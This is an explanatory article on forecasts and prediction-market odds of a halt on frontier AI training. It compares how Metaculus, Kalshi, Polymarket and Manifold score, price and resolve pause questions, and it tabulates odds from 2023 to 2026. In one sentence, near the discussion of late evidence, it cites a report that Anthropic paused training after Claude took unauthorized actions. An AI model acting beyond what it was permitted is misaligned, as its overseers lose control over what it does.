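# Forecasts and prediction-market odds of a halt on frontier AI training

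## What is being forecast and where the numbers come from

Forecasts of a halt on frontier AI training are numerical estimates of the chance that this training will stop before some date. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data, and frontier training is training that developers intend to produce the most capable models of their time. A halt is any stop to frontier training, temporary or permanent, whoever orders it. Users of forecasting websites, traders on prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events) and panels of experts have all made such estimates, using quite different methods.

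People forecast three kinds of halt. The first is a voluntary pause, in which a company stops its own training without being legally required to. The pause is partial if the company stops only some runs, models or lines of research. The second is a moratorium that a national government imposes, by statute or order, on developers under its jurisdiction. The third is a moratorium that several governments agree to. A company's executives can stop a run overnight, whereas an international agreement requires rival states to consent and find a way to verify each other's compliance.

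An international moratorium is not necessarily the least likely kind of halt. Critics usually object that a state which pauses alone gives the lead to its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In the model, a state does better to pause if it rates the harm from losing control of such a system above a certain threshold, which depends on what the rival does. Under some conditions, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither will pause while the other races. Under other conditions, the leading state pauses while the other keeps racing. The model gives no probabilities, but it shows that the odds of an international moratorium can't be inferred from the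 odds of a national one.

### Two public calls for a halt

Much of the debate goes back to two documents from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue and that systems already on the market could stay in use. It also suggested a threshold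 on the computation used in a training run as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4".

In the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 names, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute's later counts range from 71,390 on the statement's own site to 134,015 on its list of open letters. In the launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium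 in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The institute's site now dates that release to March 2026.

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement would stop different things. The letter calls for a pause, with a minimum length, on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Every frontier model of 2026 is far more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter, read literally, would now halt all frontier training. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met, but it gives no date and no measure of which training runs the ban covers. A government could enact it and still allow frontier training that did not count as developing superintelligence. It is hard to say how much training that would leave, since many leading AI companies name superintelligence as their goal.

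### Pooled forecasts and their scores

Metaculus is a forecasting website where users submit probabilities without betting money. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus lists its incentives as leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in tournaments and the desire to be right. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is now its executive director.

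Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent forecasts more weight. It can change when users join or withdraw, even if nobody changes their forecast. In a hypothetical example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

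In the full calculation, Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. With these weights, about √N of a question's N forecasters have to make new forecasts before the figure moves substantially, or about 20 out of 400. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, which is less than ten months on an eight-year question. Metaculus also excludes bots from the figure by default, and it hides the figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They can resolve it as Yes or No, declare it ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question does not cover them.

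Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so the scoring rule has to reward honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that doesn't. Suppose a user's score were the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes that a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by reporting that belief and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Metaculus uses a proper rule based on the natural logarithm of the probability that a user gave to the actual outcome, and averages the scores over the question's lifetime. The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

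The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is simpler. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a halt 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if no halt comes and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does. If the true chance is 10%, that forecaster's average score would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Forecasts of 0% and 20% would both average 0.10, so this rule is proper too. On questions that Metaculus settled for 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. However, a single question about an unlikely event is a rather poor way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If no halt comes, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and one of 10% scores 0.01, but we can't tell from those scores which was the better estimate.

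### Reading a price as a chance

A typical prediction-market contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a hypothetical Yes contract on a halt costs 10 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 15% values it at 15 cents and expects to gain 5 cents on each one. Another trader, who puts the chance at 6%, values a No contract, which pays if there is no halt, at 94 cents and expects to gain 4 cents by buying it at 90. The first trader's buying pushes the price of Yes up, and the second trader's pushes it down. The price at which these pressures balance is the implied probability, here 10%. In the lecture notes *CS269I*, Roughgarden uses expected value to show that traders buy when the price is below their own probability and sell when it is above.

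How close that price is to the traders' average belief depends on how much each of them bets. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory. The economist Charles Manski found that if traders are indifferent to risk and bet all their wealth on the side they prefer, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p², or 1% to 19% for a 10-cent contract. Other economists showed that the price equals the average belief if traders maximise the logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread symmetrically around the middle. Neither set of assumptions is obviously true of people who bet on AI policy, so 10 cents is best read as "about 10%".

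Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, runs an order book, a public list of offers. One trader, the maker, posts an offer to buy Yes or No at a chosen price, and another, the taker, accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues give an example from May 2025, a contract on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. These prices add up to $1.04 because of the gap between bid and asking prices. An offer to sell No at 72 cents is equivalent to a bid of 28 cents for Yes, 4 cents below the 32-cent asking price. The last trade was at 28 cents, and Kalshi displayed 28%.

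Polymarket, a rival exchange that completes its trades on a blockchain, instead displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, and would have shown 30% for the same offers. If the bid and ask are more than 10 cents apart, it shows the last trade price. Two or three points hardly matter for a contract near 50 cents, but they can be a large part of the figure for an event as unlikely as a halt. Fees and coarse price steps also make prices less precise as probabilities. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at price P, about 0.6 cents on a 10-cent contract. In the markets that Bürgi and colleagues studied, traders could quote only whole cents from 1 to 99, so they could not quote a price as low as a one-in-a-thousand chance.

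Polymarket also settles questions differently from Metaculus. According to its documentation, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. A dispute opens a second round of proposals. If the second proposal is also disputed, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer, and the whole process takes four to six days. A trader in a halt contract is therefore betting partly on how those voters would interpret the rules.

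The two exchanges handle billions of dollars in trades each month, but little of that trading concerns AI. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) put sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume and found dozens of markets tracking AI, with a combined $25 million.

Manifold is a play-money market. Its users trade in mana, which Manifold gives newcomers for free and does not convert into cash, and they compete for standing instead of profit. Users also write the questions, paying a fee in mana to open each market. The fee becomes a pool for an automated market maker, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the market maker keeps a weighted geometric mean of the pool constant. If the pool contains Y shares of Yes and N shares of No, and the creator opened the market at probability w, then Yʷ × N¹⁻ʷ stays fixed and the displayed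 probability is wN / (wN + (1 − w)Y).

Suppose a hypothetical market on a halt opens at 10% with 1,000 shares each of Yes and No. A user who spends 50 mana on Yes adds 50 shares of No to the pool, takes out about 405 shares of Yes, and raises the probability to about 15%. In a small pool, a single trader can therefore raise the probability by about half until somebody else trades against them.

### Panels

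In a panel, an organiser puts a question to chosen people, often specialists or superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments), and combines their answers into one figure. Panels have no prices or rolling updates. Metaculus also hires out forecasters for panels, and generally requires them to have forecast on at least 75 questions that have since been settled and to have a year of experience.

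The method of combining individual forecasts into one figure matters a good deal for unlikely events. Suppose five panellists give a moratorium probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 11.6%, more than twice the median of 5%. Some organisers prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability p to odds p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability, which here gives 5.7%.

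### Comparing deadlines

The questions also run for very different lengths of time, and a longer one gives a halt more chances to occur. A yearly rate puts them on one scale. If a halt is equally likely to begin at any moment, at a rate h per year, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−hT). Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the forecast, gives

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

with T counted from the date of the forecast to the deadline. Take two invented forecasts, one of 10% over one year and one of 23% over eight years. The 10% forecast gives h = −ln(0.90) / 1 = 0.105. The 23% forecast gives h = −ln(0.77) / 8 = 0.033. The forecast with the smaller headline number therefore implies a rate about three times as high, and a rate of 0.105 sustained for eight years would mean a 57% chance of a halt.

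The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful here. Legislatures and treaty negotiators need time, so a moratorium is much less likely next month than in a given month three years from now. An accident or an alarming new model could concentrate most of the probability of a halt in a few weeks. The rate might also rise as models grow more capable, or fall as companies and governments commit more money to competing to build them.

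Uncertainty about the rate also distorts the comparison, even if the true rate is constant. A forecaster who thinks the true yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.01 should give a halt about a 12% chance within one year and 47% within eight. The formula converts those answers to yearly rates of 0.12 and 0.08. The rate appears to fall because each year without a halt would be evidence for the lower value. A question about a short period can therefore produce a higher yearly rate than one about a long period, even if the same people answered both with the same beliefs.

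## How the rules of a question decide what counts as a halt

Two forecasts with the same deadline can be about very different events. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends as Yes or No. Settlement means applying those rules and, on a market, paying the winners. The writer of a question about a halt must choose who has to stop, how much training they have to stop, for what reason, for how long, with what legal force, and on whose evidence. Depending on those choices, a Yes could mean that one company paused an experiment for a weekend, or that the United States and China shut down frontier training together.

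Five questions show the range of events that can count as a halt. Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (question 18736) whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024, question 21270) ran from March 2024 to the end of 2025 and was about large training runs. Kalshi has a real-money contract on a pause by a major AI company before 2027. Manifold has two play-money questions, one on a company pause before 2027 and one on an international moratorium before 2034.

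### Who must stop, and how much

Most of the company questions name the companies that count. For question 21270, a pause by any one of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would have counted, but a pause by Meta or a Chinese developer would not. A play-money copy on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, uses the same criteria. Kalshi's list adds xAI to those three companies. Question 18736 had a separate answer for each company, so forecasters could give each one different odds, but it gave no figure for the chance that at least one would pause. Naming the companies avoids arguments about which ones are at the frontier, but it can leave out a company that reaches the frontier after the question opens.

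Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* uses a financial test instead of a list of companies. A company qualifies if its market capitalisation is above $100 billion or its annual revenue is above $50 billion. Market capitalisation is the value of a company's shares at their stock-market price. A developer that has never listed its shares strictly has none, so someone would have to decide whether a private valuation counts. Read literally, the test also admits companies that have nothing to do with frontier training, such as a large drug maker that shelved an internal AI project over safety concerns.

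Other questions require several parties to act together. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) required a joint commitment to constrain the capabilities of the labs' AI before 2026, so even a long, complete pause at one lab would not have counted.

The parties to a halt can also be states, as in Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. The question resolves Yes if all the major technological powers adopt the moratorium, including at least the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It also resolves Yes if a smaller coalition adopts the moratorium and commits to enforcing it against countries that stay out, using both diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions, and credible threats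 of escalation, which may include cyber or military measures. An American law that stopped all frontier training in the United States but demanded nothing of other countries would not be enough for a Yes.

The amount of training that must stop varies even more. Question 21270 required a pause on "all training runs above a certain size" but did not set the size, so the company could choose it. The company could pick a size just below its flagship run, which would stop its most important work, or one ten times larger than anything it had ever trained, which would stop nothing under way. Announcing the larger threshold would still arguably have satisfied the text. The word "all" makes the rule stricter, because the company could not exempt a favoured run above the threshold.

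Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the full terms of the exchange's contract, covers a pause in "development or training on any model" or in "any other AI research". A pause on all models above a certain parameter count (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) would qualify, but so would a suspended experiment on a small model. The contract can therefore resolve Yes while the company's frontier training continues.

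The Manifold company question is also broad. It resolves Yes for a pause or a "meaningful limitation" on AI development, and its examples include delaying a product and cutting the research budget. If a company finished training a model and then held back its release for a month, the question could resolve Yes even though no training had stopped.

The moratorium question has a much higher bar. It requires governments to pause or ban the training of frontier systems beyond a defined capability threshold, or to impose strict limits on computation or capability clearly intended to prevent AGI. A ban on autonomous weapons alone does not qualify. The rules are less clear on whether a ban on releasing frontier models would count if companies could still train them. The introductory definition covers "training or deploying" such systems, but the detailed conditions mention only training and limits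 on computation or capability.

### Reason, length and legal force

Companies stop training runs for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as failed hardware, disappointing results, or another project needing the chips. All four company-pause questions therefore count a pause only if it was made for safety reasons, but they define those reasons differently.

Metaculus question 21270 required the company to cite safety reasons, so its stated motive was enough even if it wasn't the real one. Kalshi's terms require a pause "for safety reasons" and don't mention what the company says. If a company cited safety but a newspaper reported that it had run short of money, the Kalshi contract would be harder to settle than the Metaculus question. The Manifold company question requires the announcement to give safety as the primary reason, so a company that listed safety third, after cost and quality,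 would not qualify.

Question 18736 set the narrowest condition on the reason for a pause, which had to be the detection of dangerous capabilities. A company might also pause for safety because thieves had copied a model or because its staff could no longer monitor its agents properly, but neither reason involves discovering that a model can do something dangerous. The moratorium question has no test of motive, so it could resolve Yes even if governments halted frontier training to protect jobs.

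None of the five questions sets a minimum length in its title or in the criteria quoted here, and under the criteria of question 21270, length explicitly does not matter. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. OpenAI's partial pause of August 2026, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), was much shorter. A minimum length would screen out trivial interruptions, but it would also delay settlement. With a six-month minimum, a question about a pause that began in November could not be settled until May, and a question with a December deadline would need another rule for pauses still running when it closed.

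Legal force matters most for the moratorium question. The restriction has to be "binding or enforced", backed by measures such as monitoring of computation, licences, chip controls, inspections, penalties, or plans to shut down runs that break the rules. Voluntary guidelines do not count. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce the restriction, the question defaults to No unless there is explicit evidence of planning for coercive enforcement. The question would therefore resolve No even if every leading developer in the world voluntarily stopped frontier training for a year.

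In a company question, by contrast, legal force can keep a halt from counting. According to notes on the Manifold company question, complying with regulation, such as New York's RAISE Act, is not a safety-motivated pause. If a government ordered a developer to stop and the developer announced that it was obeying, that would be a halt, and quite possibly a moratorium, but the question would probably not count it. Question 21270's criteria had no such exclusion, so the same announcement could have counted there if the developer cited safety.

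### Evidence, and the two versions of Kalshi's rules

Question 21270 required the company to announce the pause. A secret pause that a reporter uncovered would not have counted unless the company confirmed it. The Manifold company question accepts company announcements, press releases, filings with the US securities regulator, and statements by company leaders in major news outlets.

Kalshi's market page shows a short summary of the rules and links to the full terms, but the two list different sources for settling the contract. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* includes a copy of the page from February 2026. According to the summary, the contract resolves Yes if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027, and the only source is *The New York Times*. The full terms also name the four companies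 as sources.

Suppose a company mentions a short pause in an appendix to a safety report, and the newspaper never covers it. Under the full terms, the report itself counts as evidence and should be enough for the contract to resolve Yes, though someone who had read only the summary would expect No. Longterm Wiki describes the contract as effectively a market on whether the newspaper will publish a specific type of article. That description fits the summary but not the full terms, which presumably prevail because they open by stating that they apply to the contract.

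The short version has nevertheless spread. In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of prediction markets, reproduced it and listed the newspaper as the only source in Kalshi's data. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, the contract's page on another trading app, carries the same summary and adds that employees of the "Source Agencies" may not trade, but doesn't list the agencies. Under the full terms, they include the four AI companies, whose staff are best placed to know about a pause. A reader of the summary could easily think the ban covers only journalists, although a separate rule bars anyone with material non-public information from trading.

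The date of the evidence can matter as much as its source. Kalshi uses the evidence available when the contract expires, at the latest 10 a.m. Eastern time on 1 January 2027, and ignores later revisions. If a company revealed in February 2027 that it had paused a run the previous December, that would probably be too late to count. Such delays do happen. Anthropic disclosed only afterwards that it had slowed some of its work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

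Polymarket's rules can be more lenient about late evidence. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings on that exchange, distinguishes the deadline for an event from the deadline for the evidence. In a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more would strike before August 2025, the quake had to meet that deadline, but the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list it. With a similar grace period, a market on a halt by year-end could count a December pause that a company disclosed in January.

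### Who makes the decision

Kalshi's own staff settle its contracts. The exchange can review an outcome at its sole discretion before it pays, and it can set the payouts itself if the outcome can't be determined from the sources at expiry. Otherwise, Kalshi must settle by the day after the contract expires.

Metaculus administrators settle questions by the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The background text below a question does not count, except in rare cases where the criteria depend on it. Administrators can add a clarification while a question is open, but they try not to change its meaning after people have forecast on it. If a named source disappears or becomes inadequate, they look for an equivalent. They can also reverse a settlement that was wrong given the information available at the time. They settled question 18736 as No for all three companies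 on 13 January 2025, about two weeks after it closed.

On Manifold, the user who wrote a question usually settles it, though moderators can step in. But Manifold managed its copy of question 21270 itself and was to apply Metaculus's decision. It encouraged reasonably trusted users to settle the market earlier if the outcome was known and unambiguous. The copy therefore added forecasts but no independent judgement of what counted as a pause.

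On Polymarket, a disputed outcome can end in a vote by holders of the UMA token. Before the vote, people debate for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, where they post evidence and arguments. Polymarket can publish extra context for the voters, but it cannot change the question's fundamental intent. Anyone who proposes an outcome before the evidence is available loses the bond they posted, even if the outcome later proves correct.

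Voters also consider what Polymarket Guide calls the spirit of the market, meaning what a reasonable participant would have understood when it opened. In the guide's example of a market on whether someone ate a sandwich, most people would not count a hot dog, even if it fits some technical definition. In a halt market, voters could use the same reasoning to reject a weekend-long interruption that met the letter of the rules.

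The voters have not been consistent. In a 2025 market on the winner of the Chevrolet Detroit Grand Prix, the rules named official information from IndyCar, the racing series, as the primary source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. After such a consensus had formed, someone proposed a winner and another user disputed the proposal. Voters sided with the disputer because IndyCar had not yet given full official confirmation. In a market on the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, the rules also allowed credible reporting, which was enough to settle the market without a dispute.

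This matters for a halt because the first evidence of one may well be a newspaper story based on unnamed employees. If the rules allowed credible reporting as evidence, the New York precedent would support settling the question based on the story, while the Detroit precedent would support waiting for word from the company. According to Polymarket Guide, a small group in the UMA community had disproportionate influence over such decisions until July 2025. Polymarket then publicly called for a more open process.

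Two exchanges can also reach different answers about the same event. Traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the February 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone, according to *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. Fortune reported that Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on the disputed bet. Millions of people had watched the event, and the only dispute was over the word "perform". "Pause" is at least as open to interpretation, and very few people can observe a company's training runs.

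### Resolution councils

One remedy is to write tighter rules. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* cites Metaculus's advice to leave little room for discretion in resolution conditions, and it shows how hard this is with a 2016 bet about food made from cultured animal cells. By late 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, and an arbiter had to settle the bet and refine its terms.

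Some questions have a resolution council, a person or group named in the criteria who decides how the question resolves. Metaculus uses councils for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site, and it can replace a member who becomes unavailable. Question writers have also proposed councils for subjects that are hard to word exactly, such as whether the United States will pass a regulation designed to slow AI progress. Somebody has to judge what such a regulation is for, because its text may not make its purpose clear.

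A council of experts could help resolve questions about halts. It could judge whether a pause seriously affected frontier training, whether safety was the real motive, and whether a company had set the threshold for its pause so high that no training stopped. Experts could often answer these questions even where no one could have written the test in advance. But forecasters would then have to predict the members' judgement as well as the companies' behaviour. Choosing the members could also be as contentious as wording the question, because the specialists who know most about training runs often work for the developers or take public positions on whether a halt is desirable.

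### One ten-day pause under five sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a company on every list, and large enough to pass Manifold's financial test, announces on its website that it is stopping its largest training run as a safety precaution. It doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. It keeps training smaller models during the stop and restarts the large run after ten days, before any of the questions' deadlines.

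| | Metaculus 21270 | Metaculus 18736, by jleibowich and will_aldred | Kalshi AIPAUSE, full terms | Manifold company question | Manifold moratorium question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | The same three, with an answer for each | The same three or xAI | A company above the financial threshold | The US, China, EU and UK, or a coalition that coerces the rest |
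| How much | All runs above a size that the rules leave open | Any model | Any model or other AI research | A pause or meaningful limitation, including a delayed release | Frontier training beyond a threshold |
| Reason | Safety, as announced | Dangerous capabilities | Safety | Safety, as the stated primary reason | None required |
| Minimum length | None | None in the title | None | None | None |
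| Legal force | None required | None required | None required | None required, and obeying a regulation does not count | Binding or enforced |
| Evidence | The company's announcement | None named in the title | The four companies and *The New York Times* | Company statements, filings and major news outlets | A public agreement or coordinated policy |
| The ten-day pause | Unclear | No, unless dangerous capabilities come to light | Yes | Yes | No |

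The case for Yes is clearest under Kalshi's full terms, because the company paused training on a model for safety reasons and its own website is a valid source. Under the short summary, the result would be uncertain until *The New York Times* covered the pause. The Manifold company question should also resolve Yes, because its examples of concrete action include halting the training of specific models.

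Question 21270 is the difficult one because the company stopped only its largest run and did not mention a size. The ten-day pause is long enough, and the announcement cites safety. One administrator could argue that stopping the largest run trivially stops every run larger than the second largest. Another could reply that the question was about a general limit on large runs, not the stopping of a single run. If the company had announced a pause on all runs above a stated amount of computation, the answer would have been Yes, even if only the same run had stopped.

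Small changes to the story would change other answers. If the company kept quiet and *The New York Times* broke the news, Kalshi's contract could still resolve Yes, but question 21270 would resolve No because the company had announced nothing. If the company revealed the pause only after restarting the run, it would be unclear how question 21270 should resolve, because its criteria refer, in the present tense, to a company announcing that it is pausing. If the company explained that the model had shown an alarming ability to break into computer systems, question 18736 would probably change to Yes.

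### Why a broad rule should cost more

If every event that satisfies a narrow rule also satisfies a broad one, the broad rule must be at least as likely to produce a Yes. Writing N for the narrow event and B for the broad one,

P(B) = P(N) + P(B happens without N).

The last term cannot be negative. If the deadlines are the same and the terms are applied literally, almost any event that meets a rule like that of question 21270 would also meet Kalshi's full terms, because Kalshi's list includes the same three companies and a pause on all large runs is also a pause on at least one model. Kalshi's contract also covers pauses at xAI, on single models and in other research, so it should have the higher probability.

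Traders can correct a market that prices a narrow definition of a halt above a broader one that includes it. Suppose two contracts have the same deadline, and the narrow one trades at 12 cents and the broad one at 8. A trader buys Yes on the broad contract for 8 cents and No on the narrow one for 88, spending 96 cents. If neither event happens, the narrow No pays a dollar. If both happen, the broad Yes pays a dollar, and if only the broad event happens, both contracts pay. The trader makes at least 4 cents before fees, and such trades raise the broad contract's price and lower the narrow one's. Nobody can make this trade between Kalshi and Metaculus because Metaculus has no contracts to buy, so a mismatch between the two sites can persist.

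In many pairs of halt questions, either one could resolve Yes without the other. Question 18736 required only one paused model, but the pause had to be for a particular reason. Question 21270 required a wider pause, which could be for any safety reason. Similarly, an international moratorium would presumably force companies to stop training, but the Manifold question about companies might not count those that were only obeying the law.

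Extra conditions can reduce a probability quickly. The moratorium question has four that must all hold, covering what the policy does, which systems it applies to, which countries take part and how it is enforced. Suppose, for illustration, that governments agree to some kind of moratorium and that each condition has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a forecast on this question would be less than half the chance of an agreed moratorium of any kind.

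All this assumes that whoever settles a question will apply its words literally, which traders may doubt. One trader complained on Kalshi's page in January 2026 that companies "routinely pause development" and delay models over safety concerns. If that is right, a literal reading of the full terms would make Yes almost certain. Yet ClearMarket recorded the thinly traded contract at 10% on 3 June 2026, about seven months before its deadline. A trader might be 70% sure that a listed company will pause some research for safety reasons, but see only a 15% chance that such a pause would become public and that Kalshi's staff would count it. That trader would value a Yes at 0.70 × 0.15, or 10.5 cents. Another trader, who expects the staff to count any pause but sees only a 10.5% chance of one, would pay the same.

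## Odds that a company would pause, 2023 to mid-2026

Between 2023 and July 2026, forecasters consistently thought a voluntary pause was unlikely. Their probabilities ranged from 0.1% to 25%, and the highest came from a market with three traders. No company pause caused any of these questions to resolve Yes before August 2026.

### The year of the pause letter

When the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, Manifold traders were already betting on whether OpenAI or DeepMind would announce a slowdown. The market, *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, would resolve Yes if either company said before the end of June 2023 that it intended to slow or delay some AI research so that safety work could catch up. This required far less than the six-month pause the letter called for, since a company only had to state an intention to slow part of its research. The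 market drew 101 traders and about 14,000 mana in bets. Its creator asked whether anyone knew of a statement that would justify a Yes, and later resolved it as No.

The pause that the letter called for didn't happen either. The Guardian (2023) reported that six months later, companies were still developing their most ambitious systems. Max Tegmark, the scientist who organised the letter, told the newspaper that he had not expected it to stop them and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

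OpenAI went some time without training a successor to GPT-4. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023). A newsletter from the same month, *AI 8 People Can Do Reasonable Things*, described this as "something not entirely unlike a pause" and expressed hope that people who had thought a pause impossible would update their views, but noted that OpenAI had acted for its own internal reasons. If a company delays a big training run because it isn't ready, that is little evidence of whether it would give one up for safety, and the delay would not count toward forecasting questions that require a safety motive.

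### Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus question 18736, on pauses prompted by dangerous capabilities, opened in September 2023. It had 52 forecasters by the time Metaculus settled it as No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025. In a linked question, *LLM passes ARA before 2025?*, 28 forecasters gave a pause a 3% chance if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) before 2025, and 1% if none did. ARA is the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and keep running without human help. The 3% figure may partly reflect timing, because a model that passed in December 2024 would have left companies only a few weeks to react before the deadline.

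In October 2024, 82 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a pause on all training runs above a certain size at 5% (question 21270). By mid-2025 the community prediction was 2.5%, with 85 forecasters and a range of 1% to 5%. The shorter time remaining is enough to explain this fall. A 5% chance with almost 15 months left implies a yearly rate of about 0.04, and a 2.5% chance with six months left implies about 0.05.

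The figure then fell much more steeply, to 0.1% by October 2025, and it was still there on 2 November, when Metaculus counted 133 forecasters. At a yearly rate of 0.05, it should have been about 1% in October. More than 40 people had joined since mid-2025 and may have been more sceptical than the earlier forecasters, and some of the earlier forecasts may have expired. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, so the chance forecasters had in mind may have been even smaller.

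The question closed on 1 January 2026, almost certainly as No. Fortune reported that OpenAI first paused any AI development over safety in August 2026. According to the background text of a Manifold question open in May 2026, companies had added safety measures but had not paused development.

The Metaculus question on whether three or more frontier labs would commit in a joint statement to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026 had higher odds for most of the time it was open. In mid-2025 the community prediction was 10%, with 58 forecasters and a range of 5% to 17.2%. This was four times the figure for question 21270, even though three companies had to act together. Signing a statement would presumably be much easier for a company than stopping its largest runs.

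By 2 November 2025 the joint-statement forecast had dropped to 0.5%, with 2.3 percentage points of the fall coming in the previous week. Only one more person had forecast on the question since mid-2025, so existing forecasters must have lowered their estimates or let old ones expire. A linked Metaculus question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, records that the joint-statement question resolved as No. In the linked question, 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if the labs made the commitment and in April 2028 if they didn't. They may have thought the commitment would delay AGI by about two years, or that labs would be more likely to make it if progress was already slow.

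OpenAI might also stop under its charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist that project instead. In 2026, 29 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 8% chance that OpenAI would invoke this clause before 2031. The same question with a 2026 deadline had already resolved as No.

### The odds side by side

The yearly rates below use the formula given earlier and are approximate, especially for forecasts dated only to a month or season.

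| Question and site | Date | Probability | Forecasters or money | Deadline | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21270, Metaculus | October 2024 | 5% | 82 forecasters | End of 2025 | 0.04 |
| 21270, Metaculus | Mid-2025 | 2.5% | 85 forecasters | End of 2025 | 0.05 |
| 21270, Metaculus | 2 November 2025 | 0.1% | 133 forecasters | End of 2025 | 0.006 |
| Copy of 21270, Manifold | By December 2024 | 12% | 57 traders, 9,225 mana | End of 2025 | 0.12 |
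| Copy of 21270, Manifold | By February 2025 | 4% | 59 traders, about 14,000 mana | End of 2025 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research and development, Manifold | By February 2025 | 16% | Not known | End of 2026 | 0.09 |
| Joint statement, Metaculus | Mid-2025 | 10% | 58 forecasters | End of 2025 | 0.21 |
| Joint statement, Metaculus | 2 November 2025 | 0.5% | 59 forecasters | End of 2025 | 0.03 |
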